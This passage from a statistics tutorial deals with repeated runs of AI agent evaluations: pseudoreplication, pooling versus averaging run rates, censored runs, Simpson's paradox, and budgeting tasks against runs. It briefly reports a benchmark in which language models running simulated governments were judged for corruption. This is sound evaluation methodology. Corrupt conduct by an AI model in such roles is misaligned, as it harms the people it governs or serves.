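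One of Hurlbert's calculations shows why more measurements from the same unit don't help. An experimenter sprays half of a field with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. The two halves already differ slightly, with averages of 52 and 50 beetles per sample and a standard deviation of 8. With three samples from each half, a test at the 5% level finds a significant difference 6% of the time. This rises to 16% with 30 samples and 88% with 300. The halves do differ, but the experimenter wrongly attributes the difference to the herbicide. If the experimenter instead sprays many small plots chosen at random across the field, the error rate stays at 5%.

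An evaluator who makes one long run with each of two prompts is in the same position. With enough transitions, the two runs will almost certainly differ significantly, even if the prompts have no effect. The closest case in ecology is what Hurlbert calls *temporal pseudoreplication*, in which a researcher measures one plot on several dates and treats the measurements as if they came from separate plots.

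In animal behaviour research, Machlis, Dodd and Fentress called the same problem the "pooling fallacy" in a 1985 paper on data sets in which individuals contribute more than one observation. *Statistics Notes*, a series for medical researchers, cites an arthritis trial with a *P* value of 0.00000001, calculated from 3,944 observations of only 58 patients, or about 68 each. In a review of 196 trials of similar drugs, 63% of the reports used the wrong unit of analysis.

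The correct analysis can weaken a result without overturning it. In an experiment with two tanks of sunfish, the fish preferred familiar companions in 17 of 18 trials in one tank and all 18 in the other. The original researchers pooled the 36 trials and reported *P* < 0.001. Lombardi and Hurlbert (1996), in *Sunfish cognition and pseudoreplication*, treated the two tanks as two observations and obtained *P* = 0.04.

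Bell, Heil and Verner (1988), in *Proportional Use of Substrates by Foraging Birds*, recommend the drastic remedy of using only the first observation of each bird, because in their model the later ones add no information about the proportions of interest. For an agent, this would usually waste data. With *r* = 0.1, keeping only the first failed call of run F would leave one observation instead of the equivalent of 8.7 independent ones. The first failure in a run may also differ from the later ones, which occur when the context has filled with errors.

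### When pooling is defensible

If runs do not differ, *r* is zero, the design effect is 1, and differences between runs give no reason to group the transitions by run. Colegrave and Ruxton (2017), in *Statistical model specification and power*, make the same point with an imagined experiment on tomato plants. Ten greenhouses hold forty plants each, and five of the greenhouses get a new humidifier. If growing conditions were known to be identical in all ten apart from the humidifiers, each plant could count as an independent observation. In practice nobody knows this, so they would use the ten greenhouse averages.

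Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the concern about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of statistical independence, randomization and hypothesis testing. Hurlbert (2010) replied to a later article by Schank and Koehnle by listing twelve alleged errors in it. Bart, Fligner and Notz (1998), in *Pseudoreplication*, call the original point made by Hurlbert and by Machlis and colleagues "incontrovertible", but note that later disputes often involved vaguely defined populations and non-random samples, and that even experts may not agree on how to analyze such cases.

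Part of the disagreement disappears once the analyst states the claim being tested. Lombardi and Hurlbert accept that repeated measurements on one individual can often count as independent, but add that nobody can judge this without knowing the exact hypothesis. Serial dependence aside, the sixty calls in run F can count as sixty observations of that run's rate, but they can count as sixty observations of the agent's underlying rate on the task only if the rate is the same in every run.

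Equal rates are a strong assumption for agents. The assumption is most plausible for a short, routine task in a stable environment, where the agent has few ways to start differently, and least plausible for open-ended work, where an early choice of strategy determines most of what follows.

### Testing the six runs for differences

A common check is whether the runs differ by more than chance would explain. In the example, the agent repeated 20 of 80 failed calls, or 25%. If every run had that rate, a run with *m* failed calls would have 0.25*m* repeats on average, with a variance of *m* × 0.25 × 0.75. The *chi-square test* squares the difference between the actual and expected repeats in each run, divides it by this variance and sums the results across runs.

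| Run | Failed calls | Repeats | Expected repeats | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.00 |
| E | 10 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| F | 60 | 12 | 15.0 | 0.80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 20.0 | 9.60 |

Estimating one rate from six runs leaves five degrees of freedom. If the runs had the same rate, chance would produce a total of at least 9.6 about 9% of the time (*p* = 0.09), so the differences between runs are not significant at the 5% level.

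The conversion from 9.6 to 0.09 uses a smooth curve that is accurate only when the expected counts are large. A common rule requires at least five expected events and five expected non-events in each run, and only run F meets it. A run with two failed calls can add only 0.67 or 6.00 to the total, so the total moves in jumps. An exact calculation over every way of distributing the 20 repeats among the 80 calls gives a *p* of 0.08, close to the curve's 0.09. The result still depends almost entirely on run D. If the agent had repeated only one of the two calls there, the total would have been 4.35 and *p* would have been 0.50.

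Both versions of the test also assume that calls within a run are independent. Dependence between successive calls makes the observed rates vary more between runs, so a significant result would not prove that the underlying rates differ.

The *p* of 0.09 also doesn't justify treating the runs as alike. Hurlbert illustrates the mistake with an invented study of whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles. An ecologist fences two of four plots against foxes. Males make up 63% and 56% of the voles in one pair of plots, and 60% and 43% in the other. Neither pair differs significantly, so the ecologist pools each pair, compares 61% with 44%, and concludes that foxes affect the sex ratio (*p* < 0.05). But the effect comes from the plot with 43% males, which supplied 227 of the 303 animals and so largely determines the pooled percentage for its pair.

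Colegrave and Ruxton call this practice *test-qualified pooling*. In one set of simulations they review, researchers pooled only if the first test gave a *p* above 0.35, a stricter condition than usual. The later test had a nominal error rate of 5% but generally gave false positives 7% to 11% of the time. Pooling also reduced the power to detect real effects more often than it substantially increased that power. Colegrave and Ruxton advise against the practice in planned experiments, such as repeated runs of one task, but find it harder to give a simple rule for purely observational data, such as logs from ordinary use.

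*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests whether steps before the current state affect the next transition, and whether the times to success fit the model. If either test fails, it advises splitting the logs before pooling transition counts. All seven of its controlled sets of logs passed the second test, with *p* values of at least 0.78. A pass on real logs would show only that the test found no mismatch, and a small set of runs can pass even if the runs differ.

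If *r* were 0.1, run F's sixty calls would count as fewer than nine separate ones, but with only the six runs in the example, the test would usually miss a difference that large. The chi-square total would average about 7.8 instead of 5, and significance at the 5% level requires 11.1. The observed total of 9.6 would be the average if *r* were 0.16, and run F's calls would then count as about six. This estimate of *r* is as fragile as the test, because one fewer repeat in run D would have made it zero.

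## Combining runs of unequal length

In the six-run example, the agent repeated 20 of its 80 failed calls. Dividing all events by all opportunities gives a *pooled rate* of 25%. Averaging the six run rates (50%, 0%, 50%, 100%, 30% and 20%) gives a *mean of run rates* of 41.7%. Both calculations are correct, but seen alone, each gives a quite different impression of the agent.

### What each average describes

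A failed call picked at random from all 80 has a 25% chance of being one that the agent repeated. The chance is 41.7% if a run is picked at random first, and then a failed call within it. A team that pays for every wasted call needs the first number, but a user about to start a single run may care more about the second.

Run F supplies 75% of the failed calls, so it has 75% of the weight in the pooled rate but only a sixth of the weight in the mean of run rates. Without F, the pooled rate would be 8/20, or 40%. A common measure of how unequal such weights are is

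(sum of the run lengths)² / (sum of the squared run lengths)

where length means the number of opportunities. For six runs of equal length this gives 6. For the runs in the example it gives 6,400/3,728, or about 1.7, so by weight the pooled rate depends on fewer than two runs. The mean of run rates has the opposite weakness, because D's two failed calls count as much as F's sixty. One fewer repeat in run D would lower the mean by 8.3 percentage points and the pooled rate by only 1.3.

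Real sessions are even more unequal. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published logs of 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex in their daily work. The median session had 25 tool calls and the mean was 101. A quarter of sessions had at most 8 calls, and the longest 1% had about 1,438 or more. The longest 1% of sessions therefore supplied at least 14% of all calls, while the shorter half supplied at most 8%. A larger public collection on the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has nearly the same distribution, with a median of 23 calls and a 99th percentile of 1,262. A session can contain many user requests, but the number of calls per request is just as uneven, with a median of 2 and a 99th percentile of 113. These developers were doing different work, so the figures don't show how much length varies between repeats of one task.

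If every run has the same underlying rate and length is unrelated to behaviour, the pooled rate and the mean of run rates both estimate that underlying rate, and the pooled rate is more precise. At an underlying rate of 25%, the standard error for the six runs would be 4.8 percentage points for the pooled rate and 9.9 for the mean of run rates. If the runs differed enough to give an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the pooled rate would lose this advantage, with a standard error of 11.4 points compared with 10.9 for the mean of run rates.

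The example's two averages differ because the short runs have higher rates. The agent repeated five of ten failed calls in the short runs (A to D) and 15 of 70 in the long runs (E and F). If all 80 calls had the same chance of a repeat, the ten calls in the short runs would include at least five of the 20 repeats about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that length and behaviour are linked, especially as the split between short and long runs was chosen after seeing the data.

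### When averaging the run rates misleads

The mean of run rates can be wrong even if the agent's probability never changes. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, demonstrate this with three flips of a fair coin. An observer records each flip that follows a heads, then calculates the share of recorded flips that were heads. Two of the eight possible sequences, TTT and TTH, leave nothing to record. The other six are equally likely.

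| Sequence | Recorded flips | Heads among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The six rates average 5/12, or 41.7%, although the coin is fair. (The match with the six agent runs is a coincidence.) Pooling gives four heads in eight recorded flips, which is 50%. The observer records a flip only if the previous one was heads, so sequences with many heads tend to have more recorded flips. Those sequences should count for more, but averaging the rates weights every sequence equally.

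The bias shrinks as sequences get longer, but it can persist even in long sequences when the analyst looks at what follows a streak. Suppose an agent repeats each failed call with an independent probability of 25%, and a run contains 100 failed calls. By Miller and Sanjurjo's calculation, the repeat rate right after three repeats in a row averages 16%. An analyst who compared this with 25% would wrongly conclude that the agent tends to break out of its loops. In basketball research, a 1985 study found no sign that players shoot better after several hits, but the same data showed significant streaks when Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias.

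Estimates of serial dependence have this problem too. Averaging within-run estimates from many short runs makes successive events look less alike than they are.

A larger bias arises when the behaviour ends the run. Suppose an agent tries an unreliable command until it works, and each try succeeds with probability 25%. Every run contains exactly one success, so a run with *n* tries has a rate of 1/*n*. A quarter of the runs succeed on the first try and have a rate of 100%. The mean of the run rates is 46%, and adding more runs does not bring it closer to 25%. The pooled rate approaches 25% as runs are added, but it is slightly too high when there are few, averaging about 28% over six runs.

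The error goes the other way when an event prolongs the run. Suppose a tool is permanently broken and the run ends as soon as the agent does anything except repeat the call. A run with *n* failed calls then contains *n* − 1 repeats. If the agent repeats a failed call with probability 25%, the mean of run rates is only 14%, while pooling again gives 25%.

Other measures computed run by run can depend on length. Thakur, in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, measured distinct words as a share of all words in an agent's reasoning. A short text automatically scores higher because it has less chance to reuse words. The gap between successful and failed runs was 0.89 standard deviations before Thakur controlled for length and 0.59 afterwards.

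### Runs cut off by a limit

Most evaluations limit the length of a run. According to *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), the coding agent RepairAgent stops after 40 iterations, while OpenHands allows up to 100. A run that reaches its limit before ending on its own is *censored*. Excluding censored runs can distort a rate more than either kind of averaging does.

Suppose the agent with the unreliable command may try at most three times. The table shows the expected results for 64 runs.

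| Outcome | Runs | Tries | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first try | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Success on the second try | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Success on the third try | 9 | 27 | 9 |
| Cut off after three failures | 27 | 81 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 148 | 37 |

An analyst who keeps only the 37 successful runs finds 37 successes in 67 tries, or 55%. Including the 27 censored runs adds 81 failed tries and brings the rate back to 37/148, or exactly 25%. Averaging the success rates of all 64 runs still gives too high a figure, 39%.

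The counting rule for the six runs is consistent with keeping censored runs. If a run ends on a failed call that the agent had no time to react to, the rule drops only that call and keeps all the earlier ones.

*Time-to-event methods*, which medical researchers developed to study survival, handle censored runs directly. They estimate the *hazard*, the probability that the event happens at a given step if it has not happened before. A censored run counts in the denominator at every step it reached. In the table, the hazards are 16/64, 12/48 and 9/36, all 25%. Multiplying the chances of no event, 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, gives a 42% probability of getting through three tries without a success. A *Kaplan-Meier curve* plots the probability of no success so far at each step, and the area under it up to the limit is the average number of tries used, here 2.3.

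*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these methods to the step at which an agent first makes a claim, which ends its part in the episode. Agents that never make a claim are censored at step 20. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) does the same for the minute at which an agent gives in and eats an imaginary marshmallow. Both papers then fit a logistic regression to the hazard to estimate how experimental conditions change it.

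A hazard that falls over time does not show that any agent's behaviour changed. Suppose half of all runs have a 50% chance of success on each try and the other half have 10%. The hazard on the first try is 30%. Runs from the better half tend to finish sooner, so a growing share of the remaining runs come from the worse half, and the hazard drops to 24% on the second try and 19% on the third. The usual methods assume that censoring is unrelated to what would have happened next. A fixed step limit usually satisfies this assumption. A token limit may not, since an agent stuck in a loop of long outputs would reach it sooner.

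Some runs never properly start, and the evaluator has to decide whether they count. In *VAmoS Bench*, 57 of the 3,300 simulated phone calls received no verdict, nearly all because the call never connected, and the benchmark counts them as failures. This choice matters most for an agent built entirely from NVIDIA models, which did not answer 33 of its 300 calls. Its completion rate was 28 percentage points lower than that of the same software with other models, but 22.7 points lower among answered calls. A bank choosing a phone system needs the first figure, because callers who get no answer have not been helped, while a researcher studying how the models handle a conversation needs the second.

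Counting the 57 calls also keeps every sweep of the benchmark at 100 calls, so the pooled completion rate equals the mean of the three sweep rates. The median of all response times, however, generally differs from the average of the three sweep medians, so *VAmoS Bench* recomputes medians from the combined calls.

### When pooling misleads

Pooling corrects the estimates in the coin-flip and retry examples because the probability is the same at every opportunity. It can mislead when long runs behave differently from short ones. Suppose nine runs contain five failed calls each, with one repeat per run, and in a tenth the agent gets stuck and repeats 44 of 55 failed calls. The pooled rate is 53% (53/100), although the agent repeated only 20% of failed calls in each of the other nine runs. The mean of the run rates is 26%, which is closer to a typical run but doesn't show that there are two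 kinds of run. The most useful summary would report the ordinary runs and the stuck run separately.

Statisticians call this *informative cluster size*. For agents, we can call it *informative run length*, meaning that the length of a run is related to the behaviour being measured. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the example of pregnant animals exposed to a poison. The most susceptible mothers lose more fetuses and have more birth defects among their surviving young. Small litters therefore have high defect rates, and pooling all the young gives the least weight to the mothers that were harmed most.

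Failed runs of coding agents tend to be longer than successful ones overall, but shorter when runs of the same task are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found the same pattern for each of 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, with gaps from 14% to 112%. Harder tasks lead to longer runs and more failures, which could explain much of this. In that paper's same-task comparison, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

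The second comparison removes differences between tasks but introduces differences between agents, because each agent attempted each task only once. Better agents may take more steps. Neither comparison shows whether an agent's failed attempts at a given task are longer than its successful ones, which is what matters for repeated runs.

The first comparison applies to a rate pooled over many tasks. If an agent fails half its tasks and its failed runs are 112% longer, those runs contain 68% of all steps. Any behaviour that is more common in failed runs will therefore look more common in the pooled steps than it is in an average run. Reactions to errors probably differ between failed and successful runs. *Failure as a Process* found that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful recoveries were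 also much shorter than failed ones.

### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Pooling over tasks can make the worse agent look better. Suppose two agents attempt two tasks and have different numbers of failed calls on each. The table gives repeats over failed calls.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Pooled rate | Mean of task rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/10 (10%) | 24/40 (60%) | 25/50 (50%) | 35% |
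| Agent 2 | 8/40 (20%) | 7/10 (70%) | 15/50 (30%) | 45% |

Agent 2 has the higher repeat rate on both tasks but the lower pooled rate, an instance of *Simpson's paradox*. Both agents repeat far more often on task 2, and most of agent 1's failed calls come from that task. The pooled comparison therefore reflects both how the agents react to failures and which tasks those failures come from. The counts are also too small to establish that agent 2 has a higher underlying repeat rate on either task.

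The solution is to give each task the same weight for both agents. Agent 2 is 10 points higher on each task, so its overall score is 10 points higher whatever the common weights are. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls a comparison "target-sensitive" if changing the weights can affect its conclusion. Huang also calculates how far the weights would have to shift before one agent's lead disappears. If an agent has no runs on some task, no choice of weights allows a comparison that includes that task.

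Huang's results suggest that too little data is a more common problem than the choice of weights. The top ten entries for SWE-bench Verified form 45 pairs. When Huang gave each software project equal weight, the conclusion was sensitive to the weights for one pair and stable for five. For the other 39, the difference was either smaller than 2 points or too uncertain to identify a winner.

Differences between tasks can also create an apparent effect where there is little or none. Thakur found that runs in which the agent searched the code before editing it succeeded 12 to 13 points more often than the others. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the gap was only 1 to 2 points. Agents had searched first more often on the easier tasks, so most of the gap in the pooled comparison was due to task difficulty.

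### Asking whether anything happened in a run

Some evaluators count the runs in which the behaviour occurred at least once, instead of calculating a rate per opportunity. This makes sense for serious harm, since a user whose files an agent has deleted is unlikely to care how many other commands were safe. But the measure depends heavily on run length. If an event has a 2% chance of occurring at each independent step, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* steps is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 18% for 10 steps and 87% for 100. An agent that works longer will look more dangerous even if its risk per step is the same.

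In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) used this kind of measure for simulated governments run by language models. Another model judged 28,112 transcript segments for corruption, and a run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment met the threshold. They preferred this measure to a rate per segment because that rate depends on where the transcript is divided, but they acknowledge that their measure still depends on the run's length.

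The main results cover 180 runs, so if all the segments came from these, the average run had about 156 segments. At that length, if each segment independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, 79% of runs would count as failures. The judge's false alarms add up in the same way, so even a low false-alarm rate could affect many runs.

With GPT-5 mini in the official roles, seven of eight runs failed under the "communist" template and three of ten under the "socialist" one. If each run had 156 independent segments, those results would imply failure rates of about 1.3% and 0.2% per segment. If runs under one template were longer, length would explain part of the gap. Transcript lengths could well differ, since the two templates have 21 and 23 agents, and the "federal" one has 28. Another model, Qwen3.5-4B, failed in every run under all three templates. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that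 its capability overwhelmed the effect of the form of government. But once nearly every run contains a failure, the share of failed runs cannot show whether one template produces twice as many failures as another.

In the six-run example, the agent repeated at least one failed call in five runs. If it repeated 25% of failed calls, it would do so at least once in 44% of runs with two failed calls and in almost all runs with sixty. An evaluator can make runs more comparable by checking whether an event occurred within, say, the first ten failed calls, and treating shorter runs as censored.

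### Choosing the quantity before the method

No statistical method can determine whether runs or opportunities should have equal weight. Medical researchers face the same choice when a trial assigns whole hospitals to a treatment, since they can average over patients or over hospitals. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, note that the two averages can differ when outcomes or treatment effects depend on hospital size. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* therefore recommends first stating what is to be estimated and then choosing an analysis that estimates it.

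Trials often don't state which average they are estimating. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, a review of published trials, found 11 that used methods suited to one of the two averages, but none clearly stated which. About half of the reviewed trials used models that assume cluster size is uninformative. Only three trials reported the size of each cluster, so readers of the others could hardly check that assumption. An agent evaluation can avoid this problem by publishing the events and opportunities for each run, as the six-run table does.

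*Leaving one run out* at a time shows how much each average depends on particular runs.

| Run left out | Pooled rate | Mean of run rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 42% |
| A | 24% | 40% |
| B | 26% | 50% |
| C | 24% | 40% |
| D | 23% | 30% |
| E | 24% | 44% |
| F | 40% | 46% |

Leaving out any single run other than F barely changes the pooled rate. The mean of the run rates changes most when D or B is left out, and each of those runs has only two failed calls. This check takes a minute and is often more informative than an interval, but it can't show which average is right.

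*Resampling whole runs*, or the cluster bootstrap, gives an interval for the pooled rate. The analyst draws six runs at random from the original six, allowing repeats, computes the pooled rate, and does this thousands of times. Calls from the same run stay together, so the method preserves the dependence between them. In the example, the middle 95% of the pooled rates extends from 21% to 57%. Treating the 80 calls as independent would give 17% to 35%.

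Six runs are too few for this method to be reliable. About a third of the resamples omit F, and their rates centre near 40%, while the others stay close to F's 20%. The lower limit of 21% is misleadingly high because F is the only long run, so the method cannot account for the possibility that another long run might have had a rate of 5%. For the mean of run rates, the usual formula for six independent values gives an interval from 6% to 78%.

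### Reweighting and partial pooling

If the target rate counts every run equally, an analyst can weight each opportunity by one divided by the number of opportunities in its run. Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed a version of this in 2001 called *within-cluster resampling*. It draws one observation at random from each cluster (here, a run), analyses the resulting independent sample, and averages the results over many draws. As *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* explains, Williamson, Datta and Satten showed in 2003 that weighting gives practically the same answer with less computation.

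For a simple rate, both methods give the mean of run rates, which is 41.7% for the six runs. They are more useful when the analyst also wants to estimate how the rate depends on something else, such as the type of error. Neither method removes the bias that arises when runs end on an event. In the retry example with no limit, they give 46%, which is the chance that a randomly picked try in a randomly picked run was the successful one. That figure correctly describes the logs, but the probability that the agent's next try succeeds is 25%.

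*Partial pooling* is a compromise between the pooled rate and the mean of run rates. It treats the run rates as draws from a common distribution and weights each run by its effective sample size. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, F's sixty calls count as 8.7 independent calls and D's two calls as 1.8. F's share of the weight falls from 75% to 39%, and the overall estimate is 34%. The estimate would equal the pooled rate at a correlation of 0 and the mean of run rates at a correlation of 1.

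Partial pooling also improves the estimates for individual runs by moving each towards the overall rate, with short runs moving the most. Run D goes from 100% to 46%, B from 0% to 28%, and F only from 20% to 22%. However, these estimates depend on the assumed correlation, which is very hard to estimate from only six runs.

The method also assumes that run length is uninformative. When it isn't, the result may not match either average. *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials* tested a standard model of this general kind on simulated trials with informative cluster size. The true odds ratio was about 0.89 to 0.90 when every cluster had equal weight and 0.84 to 0.85 when every person did. The model's estimates averaged 0.92 to 0.93, above both true values.

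Seaman and colleagues point out that methods allowing for informative length reduce precision when they are not needed. An analyst with many runs can fit both kinds of model and compare the results. With six runs, the two averages and the table of counts are more informative than a model whose assumptions nobody can check.

### Fixing the length in advance

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by giving every run the same number of opportunities. Miller and Sanjurjo note that the bias they describe disappears if the researcher continues until a fixed number of relevant trials has occurred. An evaluator who deliberately breaks tools could likewise keep breaking them until the agent has faced ten failures. This only works if the agent can't finish or give up before then, which is hard to arrange in realistic tasks.

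Runs are easy to combine in repeated games with a fixed number of rounds. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds. In half of the games, the players could exchange a message before each round. The researchers measured how often an agent switched between its two possible actions from one round to the next. Each agent made nine transitions, so each complete game contributed 18 and the pooled rate equalled the mean of the game rates. Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. The researchers computed intervals by resampling whole games, because the choices of two players in one game are not independent.

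They avoided measuring the average length of an unbroken streak because the tenth round cuts off any streak still in progress. The switch rate does not have this problem, and every transition counts as an opportunity whatever the agent did before. The denominator for a rate of switching after one particular action would vary from game to game, and averaging that rate over short games would bring back the coin-flip bias.

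Lorè and colleagues excluded 39 of the 19,200 games, including 25 that ended early, from their main analysis because of errors in the output. When they repeated the analysis with all available transitions from these games, the overall reduction in switching changed from 44.88 to 44.85 points, and none of the 96 separate comparisons changed its classification. A large change was unlikely because only 0.2% of games were affected, but the same check would be important in an evaluation where a step limit cuts off a fifth of the runs.

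When all runs have the same fixed length, the conclusions also apply only to that length. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents based on Qwen 2.5 switched on all nine transitions. Lorè and colleagues caution that nine transitions are too few to distinguish a settled cycle from one that would stop if the game continued. More ten-round games would make the estimate of early switching more precise, but only longer games could show what happens after the tenth round.

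## Deciding how many runs to make, how long and on how many tasks

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the claim the runs have to support. The claim may be about an agent's average score on a fixed benchmark, its average over all tasks of a similar kind, the rate of a behaviour on one task, or the difference between two agents. For example, more runs of one task help to estimate the rate of a behaviour on that task, but hardly help to estimate the agent's average over all similar tasks.

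### Two sources of error in an average score

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* tasks at random from a large population and runs each one *T* times. A task's observed pass rate differs from the population average for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than average, and the agent may have been lucky or unlucky in its *T* runs. The first deviation has the between-task variance. The second has the within-task variance divided by *T*, because averaging over *T* runs evens out some of the luck. The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over *n* tasks divides the sum by *n*:

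variance of the mean score = between-task variance / *n* + within-task variance / (*nT*)

Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula and point out that more runs per task shrink only the second term. If the claim is only about the *n* tasks in the benchmark, the first term disappears, because the claim doesn't generalize to other tasks.

The common shortcut of treating all *nT* outcomes as independent draws can badly misstate the margin of error. In the GAIA results of Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-5 with search scored 44.2% on the 26 questions of Level 3, with 64 runs of each, or 1,664 runs in total. The shortcut gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points, which is too wide for a claim about those 26 questions alone and far too narrow for a claim about questions of that kind in general. The first margin should be about 1.5 points, since differences in difficulty between the questions add no error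 when the agent attempts each one equally often. The second should be about 16 points. Mustahsan and colleagues give the shortcut as their formula for the standard error, but the interval in their results table, 28% to 60%, matches the 16-point margin calculated by task.

Milletarì and Kundu made the same comparison on simulated data, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error for the population average was 7.3 points, and the shortcut gave 2.5. As they added runs, the shortcut's standard error kept falling, while the correct standard error levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

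Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how quickly the benefit of repeating each task shrinks. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs of each task cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but even unlimited runs cut it by only two thirds. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to remove run noise. In an idealized true-or-false test, temperature 0 turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0. This removes the run noise but triples the between-task variance, which repeats can't reduce.

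### More tasks or more runs

Published advice seems to conflict on how to divide a budget between tasks and runs. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more tasks with fewer runs of each, while Bjarnason and colleagues recommend more runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues want to estimate an average over tasks of a given kind. If the total number of runs is fixed, so is the second term of the formula, and only more tasks can reduce the first. In their example, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would nearly halve that lower error. But with only one run per task, you can't tell how much of the variation comes from the tasks and how much from the agent, so it is worth repeating at least some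 tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues want to know whether one agent scores higher than another on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Their sweeps already include every task, so only more sweeps can reduce the error. Mustahsan and colleagues give the same advice for an evaluator who has run out of tasks, so the two recommendations are compatible.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many sweeps per agent a test at the 5% level needs to reach 80% *power*, the probability of detecting a real difference. The table's columns show their results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they use for the score of one sweep.

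| True difference | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula behind the table is

sweeps per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a difference of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.5, this is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 = 35.3, which rounds up to 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of sweeps. Raising the power to 95% increases the number for a 2-point difference from 9 to 15.

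The small entries are optimistic because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. One sweep gives no estimate of it and two give a very poor one, so an evaluator who relies on these entries has to take the standard deviation from earlier work. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against doing for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

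Measuring an agent's consistency requires a different number of runs. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs per task on GAIA's two easier levels, and after at least 32 on the hardest, Level 3. The estimate settles slowly partly because leftover run noise inflates it when there are few runs per task. With that noise subtracted, the estimates for GPT-4o on Level 3 are 0.28 at eight runs and 0.30 at 64, so eight may be enough.

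### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's pass rate from the other's on each task and average the differences. Tasks that are hard for both agents then add no noise to the comparison. In an example from Miller without run noise, the two agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third without more runs.

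The number of tasks needed for a paired comparison is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>²/*T*<sub>A</sub> + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²/*T*<sub>B</sub>) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the difference to be detected, *σ*<sub>A</sub>² and *σ*<sub>B</sub>² are the two agents' within-task variances, and *T*<sub>A</sub> and *T*<sub>B</sub> are their runs per task. *ω*² measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. With *ω*² = 1/9 and no run noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks. Another of Miller's examples has 198 tasks and a within-task variance of 1/6 for each agent. Going from one run per task to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

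If the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark, *ω*² drops out and the formula becomes the one behind the power table. The 36 sweeps can therefore establish a 1-point advantage on those 500 issues, but usually not on similar issues in general. However many sweeps the evaluator made, the general claim would require the gap between the agents to be almost the same on every issue, with a standard deviation below 8 points.

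*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) uses pairing to compare coding agents with different sets of tools on 93 or 100 tasks, with three runs of each. The analysis averages the three runs, then takes one difference per task. On one benchmark, costs varied so much between tasks that their standard deviation was about ten times the standard error of the paired difference, and several main results were significant only with pairing.

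Averaging the repeats first also makes it obvious when a study has too few tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with five tasks, each run three times per configuration. Averaging those runs leaves five paired differences. Even if all five favour the same agent, a test that uses only their signs and ranks gives a *p* of 0.06.

The order of the runs matters too. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises against testing one system in the morning and the other in the afternoon, since any change in the machines or the network would look like a difference between the systems. It is better to run both systems on each task, close together and in random order, so that slow servers affect both about equally.

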